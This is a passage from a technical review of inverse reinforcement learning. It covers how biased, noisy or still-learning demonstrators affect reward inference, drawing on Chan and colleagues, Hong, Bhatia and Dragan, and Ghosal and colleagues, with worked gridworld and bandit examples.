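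That environment was a 5-by-5 gridworld with ice, holes and two reward squares. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and to one side otherwise. Falling into a hole gives a reward of -10, and each reward square is worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so there are 25 candidate reward functions. In one layout, a rational agent always detours round a hole towards the square worth 4, whether the other square is worth 1 or 0. A myopic agent with a horizon of 5 goes to the other square if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0. An observer can therefore tell these two reward functions apart from the myopic agent's behaviour but not from the rational agent's.

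The optimist is a similar case. Near the hole, a rational agent retreats whichever square is worth more, because it would lose more by falling in than it could gain from either square. The optimist ignores the danger and heads for the better square, so its direction shows which one that is.

The general explanation uses mutual information, which measures how much an observer's uncertainty falls on seeing the behaviour. For a reward θ and a planner *d*, it is

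$$I(\theta; d(\theta)) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid d(\theta))$$

where *H*(θ) is the uncertainty before seeing the policy and *H*(θ | *d*(θ)) is the average uncertainty afterwards. With 64 equally likely rewards, *H*(θ) is 4.16. A planner that returns a different policy for every reward has the maximum mutual information, and one that always returns the same policy has none. Earning a high reward and varying with the reward are different properties, and a planner can have either without the other.

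Prospect bias may have failed to help because it amounts to planning optimally for a transformed reward, so it adds no new way for behaviour to depend on the reward. The other planners change how the agent weighs chances, delays or mistakes.

### Two propositions and what they need

Chan and colleagues prove that the difference can be as large as information theory allows. If one action always gives a positive reward θ and all others give none, a rational agent takes that action for every θ, so its policy reveals nothing about the size of the reward. Another planner could number all the possible policies and return policy number θ. Anyone who knows the numbering can then work out the reward exactly. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this planner, which encodes the reward in its choice of policy, is contrived.

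The other proposition concerns the Boltzmann-rational planner, which researchers use in practice. Suppose the environment has one state and two actions, one that gives a reward of θ and one that gives none. With β = 1, the agent takes the rewarded action 73% of the time when θ is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3. Each reward produces a different probability, so an observer who knows β and the exact policy can recover θ. The rational agent's policy is again the same for all three rewards, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

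The proof assumes that the observer knows the probabilities exactly, which would take unlimited data. With β = 1, an agent chooses the worthless action about once in 8,100 tries if θ is 9 and once in 22,000 if θ is 10. Telling these rates apart would take a very long record of choices. A moderate amount of noise is more useful in practice, because the agent still favours the better action but makes mistakes often enough for the observer to estimate their rate.

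Later theory extends the comparison beyond hand-picked cases. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show exactly which rewards remain possible when an observer knows the whole policy. An optimal policy is compatible with any change to the reward that leaves the same actions optimal. A Boltzmann-rational policy allows only two kinds of change: adding a potential, or shifting reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing their average. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly excludes deterministic experts from its guarantees, because noise in the expert's choices makes the reward identifiable.

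Reducing ambiguity about the reward doesn't always help. Skalse and colleagues point out that a machine that will plan in the same environment needs only the optimal actions, which an optimal demonstrator shows directly. The finding that bias helps inference would therefore look weaker if Chan and colleagues had scored inference by percent reward in the original environment.

Chan and colleagues reply that a machine may have to act somewhere new, or with a different body, and may then need the exact reward. In their example, one action in the original environment always reaches a state worth θ, so every rational agent takes it. In the new environment, that action gives no reward. The other action reaches the good state with probability 2/7 and otherwise gives a reward of −1, so its expected value is (2θ − 5)/7. It is worth taking if θ is 3 or more and worth avoiding if θ is 2 or less. A machine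 that had learned θ from a Boltzmann-rational agent could choose correctly, but one that had watched a rational agent could not, because θ never affected what that agent did. By varying the 2/7, Chan and colleagues construct a set of new environments that together require the exact value of θ.

### A driver who leaves the road

Chan and colleagues also tested myopia in a driving simulator. The driver tries to merge into a lane with two other cars. The driver's target speed is 1.2, and the other cars travel at 0.8. The driver plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The four candidate rewards differ only in how heavily they penalise departures from the target speed, with weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4.

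| Planning horizon | Log loss | Reduction from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

With four candidates, the prior scores ln 4, or 1.386. The observer therefore learned almost nothing from watching the driver with a horizon of 7, because that driver merged between the two cars under every reward. With horizons of 3 and 5, a driver whose reward gave enough weight to speed instead left the road to overtake the car in front.

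The numbers fit this explanation closely. If two of the four rewards produced each behaviour, the observer would always be left with two candidates and a loss of ln 2 = 0.693, close to the figure for horizon 3. If three rewards produced one behaviour and the fourth produced the other, the average loss would be three-quarters of ln 3, or 0.824, the figure for horizon 5. The entire advantage of myopia in this test seems to come from one visible decision, whether to leave the road.

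Exact inference was impossible in the simulator. The Bayesian observer was given the driver's horizon but had to use an artificial model of noise, because the simulated driver's behaviour was not random. Chan and colleagues therefore also tried an existing approximate algorithm that searches for the single most probable reward. The cosine similarity between the inferred and true rewards, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.999 at horizon 3, 0.940 at horizon 5 and 0.350 at horizon 7.

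Driving according to the inferred rewards scored 0.939, 0.981 and 0.856 respectively, on a scale where the best trajectory scores 1 and going straight ahead at constant speed scores 0. The most accurate reward did not produce the best driving, and even the poor reward from horizon 7 produced fairly good driving. This part of the test covered only one true reward, and the search started from that reward, so it is weaker evidence than the log losses.

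Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act irrationally, for example myopically, when they demonstrate a task to a robot. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already proved that a demonstrator may do better by accepting less reward on an action to convey more information. *Showing versus Doing* (2016) finds in experiments that people change their behaviour when they want to signal a goal, and that even standard IRL algorithms learn more from the changed behaviour. But the demonstrators in both papers depart from the optimal path to inform the observer, whereas a myopic driver's errors are informative only where they happen to vary with the reward.

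*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) proves that observing several suboptimal agents alongside an optimal one can greatly reduce the range of rewards that fit the observed behavior.

### When the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality

All of these gains depend on knowing the demonstrator's planner. Chan and colleagues also gave the biased agents' behaviour to an observer who assumed that every agent was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. Inference became much worse, and for some biases the loss was higher than the prior's. Assuming the wrong planner raised the loss by far more than the loss varied between biases when the observer assumed the correct planner. The driving simulator gave the same result.

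Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a myopic agent in the gridworld. It walks to a small reward at the bottom of the board because the larger one at the top is beyond its horizon. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational infers that the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one, because such an agent would otherwise be unlikely to take that route.

A simplified version shows how large the error can be. The agent stands next to the bottom reward, worth 1, while the top reward, worth 4, is five moves away. Moves always succeed and γ is 0.99. The agent looks only four moves ahead, so it steps into the bottom reward, which ends the walk. The observer knows the layout and considers all 25 combinations of rewards from 0 to 4 equally likely, so the prior scores ln 25, or 3.22.

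Going to the top is worth 4 × 0.99⁴ = 3.84, and stepping into the bottom reward is worth 1. If the observer treats this as a choice between two options, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10 and these rewards would take the bottom one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{10 \times (3.84 - 1)}} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-13}$$

Dividing by the total for all 25 combinations gives the true reward a posterior probability of about 3 in 100 trillion, for a log loss of 31. The observer also assigns a 99.996% probability to the bottom reward being worth at least as much as the top one. A machine that acted on this conclusion would step into the bottom reward too and earn about a quarter of what it could.

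An observer who knew that the agent looks only four moves ahead would infer nothing about the top reward from its step, because the agent could not see that reward. The step shows only that the bottom reward is positive, if we assume that the agent wouldn't take the step for no reward. That leaves 20 of the 25 combinations and a log loss of 3.00. Myopia makes the agent's behaviour less informative here, and the correct assumption keeps the observer from inferring too much from it.

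Part of the error comes from the high β, which Chan and colleagues kept at 10 for every biased agent. With β = 1, the log loss for the same step falls from 31 to 5.4, which is still worse than the prior. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) later found that fitting β to the agent's behaviour improves inference even when the agent has systematic biases. A fixed β of 10 therefore probably exaggerates the harm of assuming Boltzmann rationality.

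But a lower β does not remove the error. If the myopic agent makes the same choice every time it reaches this square, the observer counts each repetition as further evidence for the wrong reward. Extra data therefore make this mistake worse, although they made the correctly understood agents more informative. With β = 1, each repetition eventually adds about 2.9 to the log loss, which stays at 3.00 for the observer who assumes the correct horizon.

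Shah and colleagues had found only a limited benefit from modelling biases and attributed this to their approximate neural planner. Chan and colleagues gave the observer the exact planner to measure how much a better model could help without approximation error. Their comparison does not address how an observer would learn the demonstrator's bias.

### The right bias at the wrong strength

Nobody is likely to know a person's planner exactly, so Chan and colleagues tested observers that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong parameter value. In many cases, these observers still did much better than the one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

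The simplified gridworld suggests why, and where this can fail. The myopic agent looks four moves ahead. An observer who assumes it looks two moves ahead still concludes that it could not see the top reward, and makes the correct inference. An observer who assumes it looks five moves ahead concludes that it saw the top reward and preferred the bottom one. The size of the error matters less here than whether the assumed horizon reaches a reward that the agent never considered.

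Chan and colleagues also made the observer assume the wrong kind of myopia. In one test, the demonstrator ignored everything beyond a horizon, but the observer modeled it as having a low discount factor. They also tested the reverse. In both tests, the observer again did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

In the simplified case, an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 thinks the agent values the top reward at 4 × 0.5⁴ = 0.25, less than the 1 it can have immediately, so the step remains consistent with the true reward. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.8 thinks the agent values the top reward at 1.64, and wrongly excludes the true reward. The wrong kind of myopia can therefore substitute for the right kind only if it is strong enough to explain why the agent passed up the larger reward.

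An approximate model of the bias can thus prevent the worst errors, but Chan and colleagues caution that the observer needs a precise model to use the additional information in biased behaviour. For example, the observer can infer how much a prize is worth from an optimist's route only if it knows how much danger the optimist will ignore for a given prize.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) finds the same contrast between type and strength in agents that are still learning. Its simulated demonstrators start with no information about the value of their actions and update their estimates after each walk. Like the biased planners, these learners can reveal more about their rewards than an agent whose policy stays fixed.

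In one example, an agent chooses between two actions, each of which gives an apple half the time and a banana half the time. A Boltzmann-rational agent that knows these odds chooses both actions equally often, whichever fruit it prefers. A learning agent that gets its favourite fruit becomes more likely to repeat the action, and this change in behaviour reveals its preference.

Giles and Chan then tested wrong assumptions in a 5-by-5 gridworld with 25 candidate rewards and a prior probability of 4% for the true reward. When the demonstrator was learning and the observer assumed a fixed policy, or the reverse, the average probability of the true reward after 181 walks was barely above 4%. The observer did much better when it correctly assumed a learner but used the wrong value of λ. This parameter runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much the agent learns from the rewards it later collects rather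 than from its own estimates. For a demonstrator with λ = 0.5, the probability of the true reward was at least 20% for any assumed λ between 0 and 0.8.

Giles and Chan's "barely above the prior" and Chan and colleagues' "worse than the prior" are not directly comparable, because the first describes an average probability and the second a log loss. Suppose an observer is certain of the true reward in one run out of 20 and gives it a probability of one in a million in the rest. The average probability is 5%, slightly better than the prior's 4%, but the average log loss is 13.1, about four times the prior's 3.22. Confident errors barely lower an average probability, so the mismatch between learning and fixed policies may be more harmful than Giles and Chan's figures suggest.

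## Reward error as the bias grows

Chan and colleagues found that an observer who assumes the right bias but gets its strength slightly wrong often still infers the reward well. To find a general rule, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, increase the mismatch between the demonstrator and the assumed planner step by step and test whether the error in the inferred reward grows in proportion. If it does, every improvement in models of human behaviour should also improve the inferred rewards. If a tiny mismatch can ruin the inference, learning rewards from people looks hopeless, because no model of people will ever be perfect.

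### Measuring the two errors

Hong and colleagues represent a reward as a list of numbers, θ, such as the values of the two prizes on the five-square board. Their reward error is the squared distance between the inferred list and the true one. If an observer infers prizes of 1 and 2 when the true prizes are 1 and 3, the reward error is 1.

Their planner error, the weighted policy divergence, compares how the demonstrator acts with how the assumed planner would act if it had the true reward θ\*:

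$$d(\pi^*,\tilde\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sum_a \pi^*(a\mid s;\theta^*)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s;\theta^*)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta^*)}\right]$$

Here π\* is the demonstrator's policy and π̃ is the assumed planner's. The average runs over states, weighted by how often the demonstrator visits them. The planner error is zero if the two policies agree wherever the demonstrator goes. It measures the effect of a bias on behaviour, so an extremely myopic agent that always starts next to the only prize may have an error close to zero.

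On the five-square board, both errors grow together. The prizes are 1 on the left and 3 on the right, and the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 but discounts too steeply. The observer assumes γ = 0.9, knows the value of the left prize, and watches many choices in square 2.

| Demonstrator's γ | Steps right | Planner error | Inferred right-hand prize | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
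| 0.9 | 81% | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 72% | 0.024 | 2.37 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 62% | 0.098 | 1.81 | 1.40 |
| 0.6 | 52% | 0.209 | 1.33 | 2.78 |

The reward error is nearly proportional to the planner error, staying between 13 and 16 times its size. A machine that uses the inferred reward loses nothing in any of these rows, because it would still go right from square 2. But once the demonstrator's γ falls below about 0.58, the inferred prize is too small to justify the walk, so the machine turns left and earns 41% of what it could.

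### A small bias and an unlimited error

In their negative theorem, Hong and colleagues prove that this orderly behaviour is not guaranteed. However small the limit on planner error, someone could design a bias within it that makes the reward error as large as they like. The proof uses a bandit, a problem with a single state in which the agent only has to pick an action.

A two-action bandit, with a choice between a reward of θ and nothing, is enough to see how this can happen. If the true θ is 2, a Boltzmann-rational planner with β = 1, which the observer assumes, would take the better action 88% of the time. Suppose the demonstrator is more consistent than that:

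| Takes the better action | Planner error | Inferred θ | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.1% | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.002 | 2.20 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 0.028 | 2.94 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 0.091 | 4.60 | 6.7 |
| 100% | 0.127 | No finite value | Unlimited |

In the last row, the observer's estimate keeps growing as long as the search continues. When the true reward is larger, a smaller bias is enough to cause this. For example, if θ is 10, a demonstrator that never errs has a planner error of only 0.000045.

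The observer in this example still infers correctly which action is better, but a small bias can reverse the inferred preference if the reward has very little influence on the behaviour. Suppose the agent chooses between nothing and a prize of 10 that arrives 60 steps later. With γ = 0.9, the prize is worth 0.018 at the time of the choice, so an unbiased agent with β = 1 chooses it 50.4% of the time. If a slight habit lowers this to 49.5%, the observer infers that the prize is a penalty of about 11. The planner error is 0.0002 and the reward error is about 450.

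### When the error stays in proportion

The positive theorem excludes such cases by an assumption about the assumed planner. If its policy is strongly log-concave in the reward, with constant *c*, then

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; d(\pi^*,\tilde\pi)$$

where θ̂ is the reward that maximum-likelihood IRL infers from unlimited data. Halving the planner error therefore halves the most that the reward error can be.

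The assumption requires the logarithm of an action's probability under the assumed planner to curve downwards by at least *c* at every value of the reward parameter. Its graph may have a single rounded peak, but no flat stretch or second peak. With several parameters, the same must hold in every direction.

The proof is short:

1. The observer picks the reward that gives the observed actions the highest average log-probability. The true reward fits somewhat worse, by an amount *G*.
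2. Because the curve bends by at least *c*, a reward at a squared distance *D* from the peak must fit worse by at least *cD*/2. So *D* is at most 2*G*/*c*.
3. No model can predict the demonstrator better than the demonstrator's own probabilities do. Under the true reward, the assumed planner falls short of that ceiling by exactly the planner error, so *G* cannot be larger than the planner error.

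The last step also shows that a bias distorts the inferred reward most when it looks like a different goal, as when a myopic agent passes up a distant prize and seems not to want it. *G* is the planner error minus the mismatch that remains after the observer chooses the best-fitting reward. If no reward can account for the biased behavior, nearly all the mismatch remains and the inferred reward hardly changes.

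In the two-action bandit, the curve bends by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the better action. This equals 0.25 when θ is 0, 0.045 when θ is 3 and 0.000045 when θ is 10. An observer who knows that θ lies between −3 and 3 can use *c* = 0.045, so the reward error is at most 44 times the planner error. Without a limit on θ, no positive *c* works, so the theorem doesn't apply. On the five-square board, *c* is 0.10 for right-hand prizes between 1.3 and 3, so the reward error is at most 20 times the planner error, not far above the 13 to 16 times in the table.

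So the direction in which a bias pushes the estimate matters. The steep discounter behaved more randomly than the observer expected, which moved the estimate to where the curve bends more. The overly consistent agent moved the estimate to where the curve is nearly flat, and the reward error grew disproportionately.

A second peak in the likelihood is worse than a flat stretch. Suppose an agent can enter a restaurant or stay outside, and staying outside is worth nothing. The restaurant serves two dishes, one worth θ and the other −θ. The agent will order the better one, so entering is worth |θ|. The observer sees only whether the agent enters. If it enters 88% of the time, θ = 2 and θ = −2 explain its behavior equally well. An observer who picks the wrong value has a reward error of 16 with a planner error of zero. The second peak comes from the maximum in value iteration, so an assumed planner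 can violate the condition just by planning ahead. Hong and colleagues give their own counterexample but still regard the assumption as reasonable. Later critics dispute this and also object to using squared distance as a measure.

### Wrong discount factors and wrong transitions

The theorem takes the planner error as given, but a researcher is more likely to have a guess about the bias. Hong and colleagues work out what the theorem implies for two specific biases, a wrong discount factor and wrong beliefs about transitions. Both cases require finding how much the bias can change the demonstrator's *Q* values, because a Boltzmann-rational policy with β = 1 has a planner error of at most twice the largest change in *Q*.

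Suppose that each step's reward is between 0 and *R*, the observer assumes γ, and the demonstrator uses γ\*. No state can be worth more than *R*/(1 − γ\*), and the effect of the wrong discount factor accumulates over later steps, which brings in a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The result is

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{4R\,|\gamma-\gamma^*|}{c\,(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}$$

For beliefs about transitions, let Δ be the largest total difference between believed and assumed probabilities for any one action, adding up the differences over all the next states. The same reasoning gives

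$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma R\,\Delta}{c\,(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Both bounds shrink to zero as the bias does, provided *c* stays fixed, but they are very loose. With *R* = 1, mistaking a discount factor of 0.89 for 0.9 allows a reward error of 3.6/*c*. Mistaking 0.98 for 0.99 allows 200/*c*, which is larger because a patient agent's values depend on many more future steps. If 30% of moves slip and the agent believes that only 10% do, Δ is 0.4. With γ = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1, the bound allows a reward error of 720, although a single reward between 0 and 1 can't be wrong by more than 1. Bounds like these show that the inference will be accurate once the model of the demonstrator is good enough, but they can't be used to tell whether a given model is good enough.

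### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

Only experiments can show how large the reward errors are for biases that were not designed to cause them. Hong and colleagues used three gridworlds in which moves slip 30% of the time. The demonstrator was either myopic or underestimated how random its moves were. They varied the strength of each bias to measure how reward error changed with planner error.

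The next experiments used Lunar Lander, a standard control task in which a simulated craft has to land by firing its engines. One demonstrator had a wrong model of how the craft moves, and another had stopped training before it learned to land well. The second demonstrator's errors don't follow from any single change to the planning equation, so it imitates an unskilled person better than the demonstrators with altered Bellman updates do.

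In the last test, the demonstrator was a policy cloned from the behaviour of 10 people, meaning a program that learned to predict their actions. Cloning makes it possible to use human data because the planner error depends on the probability of every action in a state, and a person supplies only one action at a time.

In all of these tests, the reward error fell as the assumed planner came closer to the demonstrator's, as the positive theorem predicts. None of the biases produced the very large errors described by the negative theorem. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no values in the text, so they support a trend but not an exact rate.

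This is encouraging evidence that ordinary biases are not adversarial ones, and Lunar Lander extends it beyond small boards. The human data add less than they seem to, because a policy cloned from ten people blends their habits, and a mistake that only one of them makes nearly disappears. The experimenter also has to assume that all ten pursued exactly the reward that the task assigned, an assumption that artificial demonstrators were meant to make unnecessary.

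The results are also compatible with the very large losses that Chan and colleagues reported. A bound proportional to the planner error allows a large reward error when the planner error is large, as it is when an observer assumes that a strongly myopic agent is nearly rational. Chan and colleagues also used log loss, which takes the observer's confidence into account, unlike squared distance.

### Demonstrators that are still learning

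The half-trained lander stopped learning before anyone recorded its behaviour. Human demonstrators usually keep learning while they are being watched, and researchers have since studied what an observer can infer from their behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove results for two kinds of learner.

The first is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per step shrinks towards zero. An observer can do nearly as well by copying it. With a single state and rewards between 0 and 1, an observer who always names the learner's previous action as the best one loses at most 1 more than the learner in total. With several states, the observer copies the learner's last action in each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

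An observer can't always recover the size of the rewards from a learner's behaviour, even if the learner has no regret. A learner that takes action 1 at every step has no regret if action 1 is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, or if all the actions are worth the same. Its behaviour is identical in both cases, so any estimate must be far from at least one of the two rewards, and watching for longer doesn't help. This is possible because the definition of no regret doesn't require a learner to try other actions.

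The other learner's choices become Boltzmann-rational as its reward estimates converge to the true values. An observer who infers the rewards by counting the learner's actions wrongly assumes a fixed policy, but the resulting error shrinks toward zero with more steps. Suppose one action is worth 2 more than the other and β = 1. The learner chooses at random for 100 steps and then knows the rewards. After 200 steps it has taken the better action 69% of the time, and the observer infers a difference of 0.80. After 10,000 steps the share is 87.7% and the inferred difference is 1.96.

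The half-trained lander would never reach that point. If the learner in this example had stopped at an estimated difference of 1, it would keep taking the better action 73% of the time, and the observer would infer a difference of 1 however much data it had. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the learner finishes its training. Hong and colleagues' theorem covers a learner that never finishes, but it bounds the resulting reward error only in terms of how badly the learner still behaves.

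Giles and Chan also saw the error fade in their simulated gridworld. When the observer wrongly assumed that a learner had a fixed policy, the earliest walks were the most misleading, and later walks became more informative as the learner's behavior stabilized. They take this as support for the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them.

For the Boltzmann learner, the guarantee weakens as the learner's rarest action becomes less likely, because the error bound divides by that action's probability. This is the same problem as the flat stretch of the log-probability curve described earlier. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that an observer can also reproduce the learner's eventual policy with a comparable guarantee, with a total error that grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

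In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had already shown that the accuracy of reward estimates depends on how often the learner tries inferior actions. They studied bandits with random rewards between 0 and 1, where an observer sees the learner's actions but not its rewards. If the learner tries an inferior action *n* times on average, no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(16√*n*) in estimating that action's reward. The number of times an efficient learner tries an inferior action is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles that logarithm, so the lower limit on the error falls by less than a third.

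An observer who knows the learner's algorithm can come close to this limit, because the time at which the learner gives up on an action indicates how bad the action seemed. Low regret alone does not make this possible. Guo and colleagues describe a learner that chooses at random for a fixed period and then commits to whichever action did best. It learns well, but an observer can find out only which action won. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) goes beyond bandits to agents that improve by gradient updates, and again assumes that the learning rule is known, including the size of each update.

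An observer watching an agent that is still learning recovers the agent's current reward estimates rather than the true rewards. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) aims to recover these estimates. The observer estimates the probability of each action in each round and uses it to calculate the difference between the learner's reward estimates for two actions. The observer need not know the learner's exact algorithm, as long as it is close to a reference algorithm. The error then depends on how well the observer has estimated the probabilities and how far the learner departs from the reference, much as in the positive theorem.

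Petriconi and colleagues leave out the flat stretch by scoring the inference only in rounds where both the chosen action and the learner's usual favourite have at least a minimum probability. This limit is necessary because a small error in an estimated probability distorts the inferred rewards more when one action is nearly certain. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, mistaking 50% for 51% changes the inferred difference between two rewards by 0.04, while mistaking 98% for 99% changes it by 0.70. However, the limit soon leaves few usable rounds when the learner is fast.

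Imperfect demonstrators can also mislead an observer by doing some things too often. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out that maximum-likelihood methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do frequently. If a half-trained pilot hovers because it can't land, such a method would tend to infer a high reward for hovering. They prove that maximum-entropy inference can fail badly even when some mixture of the demonstrators is arbitrarily close to optimal. They measure failure by how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short under the inferred reward, so the result does not depend on squared distance.

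Their alternative replaces the assumed planner with a stated limit on how much reward each demonstrator could be losing. The observer keeps every reward function under which each demonstrator's loss stays within its limit. Adding demonstrators can only narrow this set, and the true reward stays in it as long as no limit is too low. If someone overstates a demonstrator's skill and so sets its limit too low, the observer may discard the true reward, and more demonstrators cannot bring it back.

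## Wrong noise level, wrong horizon and wrong set of options

An observer can assume the right kind of planner but get one setting wrong. It may correctly assume Boltzmann-rational choice but misjudge β. It may correctly assume optimal planning but use the wrong horizon, or misjudge which options the demonstrator had. Researchers have tested each of these errors on simulated agents.

### Overestimating and underestimating β

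Ghosal and colleagues simulated Boltzmann-rational demonstrators with a range of β values and compared three observers. One always assumed β = 1, one estimated β first, and one knew the true β. The 10-by-10 boards had cells of four colours and a goal in one corner, and the reward gave each colour a value. The squares of these four values always summed to 1, so rewards could differ in direction but not in overall size. Each observer saw five demonstrations and computed an exact posterior over 1,000 such rewards.

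The second observer first estimated β by watching the demonstrator pursue four known rewards, five times each, and choosing the value that best explained its behaviour. Shah and colleagues' Algorithm 1 also needs known rewards, but it used 7,000 boards to train a whole planner. Twenty demonstrations are enough here because β is the only number to estimate.

The measure was normalised regret:

$$\text{regret} = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{inferred}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{true}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

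The three *R* terms are the true rewards earned by a policy that plans for the inferred reward, a policy that acts at random, and a policy that plans for the true reward. Regret is 0 if the inferred reward leads to behaviour as good as the true reward does, and 1 if that behaviour is no better than random.

When the demonstrator was much noisier than β = 1, the observer that always assumed β = 1 had far higher regret than the one that estimated β, which did about as well as the one that knew β. When the demonstrator was more reliable than β = 1, all three observers' plans had similar regret, even though underestimating β made the inferred values less accurate.

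This asymmetry comes from how the observer treats mistakes. Suppose the demonstrator chooses an option worth *g* less than the best one. Under the true reward and an assumed β̂, the probability of that choice is at most e^(−β̂*g*). If *g* is 2, this limit is 37% for β̂ = 0.5 but 0.005% for β̂ = 5, so a single mistake can lead an observer with a high β̂ to almost rule out the true reward. An observer with a low β̂ draws weaker conclusions from both good and bad choices.

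Ghosal and colleagues also argue that if the demonstrator never errs, the true reward is a best fit for any assumed β. This claim is too strong, because at any finite β a scaled-up version of the true reward fits such a demonstrator better, as in the earlier two-action bandit. The observer can still tell which option is best, which is often enough for planning.

### A lower β for biased demonstrators

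Ghosal and colleagues then used demonstrators with three of the biases that Chan and colleagues had built into the Bellman equation: myopia, extremal bias and optimism. These demonstrators chose with β = 1 according to their biased values, so the observer that assumed β = 1 was wrong only about the bias.

Estimating β still reduced regret for the myopic and extremal demonstrators. A myopic agent sees little difference between options whose rewards come late, so its choices look noisier than its β implies. For myopic demonstrators, fixing β at 0.5 instead of 1 brought performance closer to that of the fitted β, while fixing it at 5 made performance worse. When the demonstrator had both myopia and extremal bias, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the correct planner. The margins of error, about 0.1, are too wide to separate the last two.

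Fitting β did not help with optimists, because the best value varied from one reward to another and an estimate from the known rewards did not carry over to new ones. The Boltzmann formula did not fit extreme optimists well under any reward. It fitted extremely myopic agents well, but about equally well under every candidate reward, so the observer could not tell which reward was right.

As in the earlier gridworld example, lowering β does not correct the bias. Suppose a demonstrator with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.5 can take or leave a prize worth 2. It takes the prize 88% of the time when it is available at once, and 53% of the time when it is four steps away. An observer who assumes β = 1 and no discounting infers a value of 2 for the near prize and 0.125 for the far one. If both prizes are valued at 2, the single β that best fits the choices is 0.44. Using that β changes the inferred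 values to 4.6 and 0.29, but the near prize still looks 16 times as valuable as the far one.

Ghosal and colleagues also asked seven people to pursue assigned rewards on these boards, using deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved inference from their demonstrations. It made no significant difference when they instead chose the better of two routes, which they did almost perfectly.

The assumed β also affects which evidence an observer should ask for. In simulation, comparisons of two routes gave more information than demonstrations when the demonstrator was very noisy, and less when it was reliable. An observer with the wrong β may therefore request the less useful kind of evidence and then misread it.

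### When a wrong β only rescales the reward

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* seems to give a more reassuring answer. It considers soft-optimal demonstrators, which maximise expected reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. Such agents choose by the Boltzmann formula, in which, as before, scaling β and scaling the rewards have the same effect. If the demonstrator's true value is β\* and the observer assumes β̂, the behaviour is exactly what an agent with β̂ would do if its reward were

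$$\tilde r = \frac{\beta^*}{\hat\beta}\, r$$

Overestimating β therefore shrinks the inferred reward and underestimating it stretches the reward.

Rescaling would not affect a machine that planned optimally, but the paper's machine acts soft-optimally with the assumed β, so it copies the demonstrator's level of noise. The paper bounds the resulting loss by a multiple of (β\*/β̂ − 1)², and more demonstrations cannot remove this loss. The formal guarantee also requires the rescaled reward to be very close to the original. With the β of 20 and the 100-step demonstrations in the paper's experiments, a reward near the largest allowed size would meet this requirement only if the assumed β were within about 0.0005% of the true one. The rescaling itself is exact for much larger errors in β.

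A choice between two options shows why this result and that of Ghosal and colleagues can both be true. Option A is worth 2 more than option B, and the demonstrator has β = 0.5, so it chooses A 73% of the time. One observer considers every possible difference in value and has unlimited data. A second observer considers only two possibilities, that A is worth 2 more than B or that B is worth 0.1 more than A, and starts out treating them as equally likely. It sees the demonstrator choose A three times and B once.

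| Assumed β | Difference inferred from unlimited data | Probability of the true reward, with two candidates and four choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The observer with unlimited data and no restriction always finds that A is better. With two candidates and β̂ = 5, the observer concludes that B is better, although the demonstrator usually chose A. The single choice of B is plausible if the options are nearly equal but almost impossible if A is worth 2 more. The rescaled difference of 0.2 would explain the choices, but it is not one of the two candidates, and more data would make this observer more certain that B is better.

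Ghosal and colleagues' boards have the same restriction, because every candidate reward has the same overall size. *Inferring Transferable Rewards* allows rewards of any size up to a limit. There, overestimating β shrinks the reward, which keeps it within the limit, but underestimating β can push it past the limit and break the rescaling result.

Even if the rescaled reward is available, the observer needs enough data to find it. Suppose the difference between A and B could be anything from −3 to 3, with all values equally likely, and the observer has seen only one choice, which was B. If the observer assumes the correct β of 0.5, it gives A a 33% chance of being better. With β̂ = 5 it gives A a 5% chance, and with β̂ = 0.05 a 48% chance. After hundreds of choices, it would be nearly certain that A is better under any of the three assumptions.

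The behaviour must also follow the Boltzmann formula. Multiplying the whole reward by a constant cannot reproduce a bias that distorts some choices more than others, as in the example of the near and far prizes. The same condition excludes a demonstrator that never errs.

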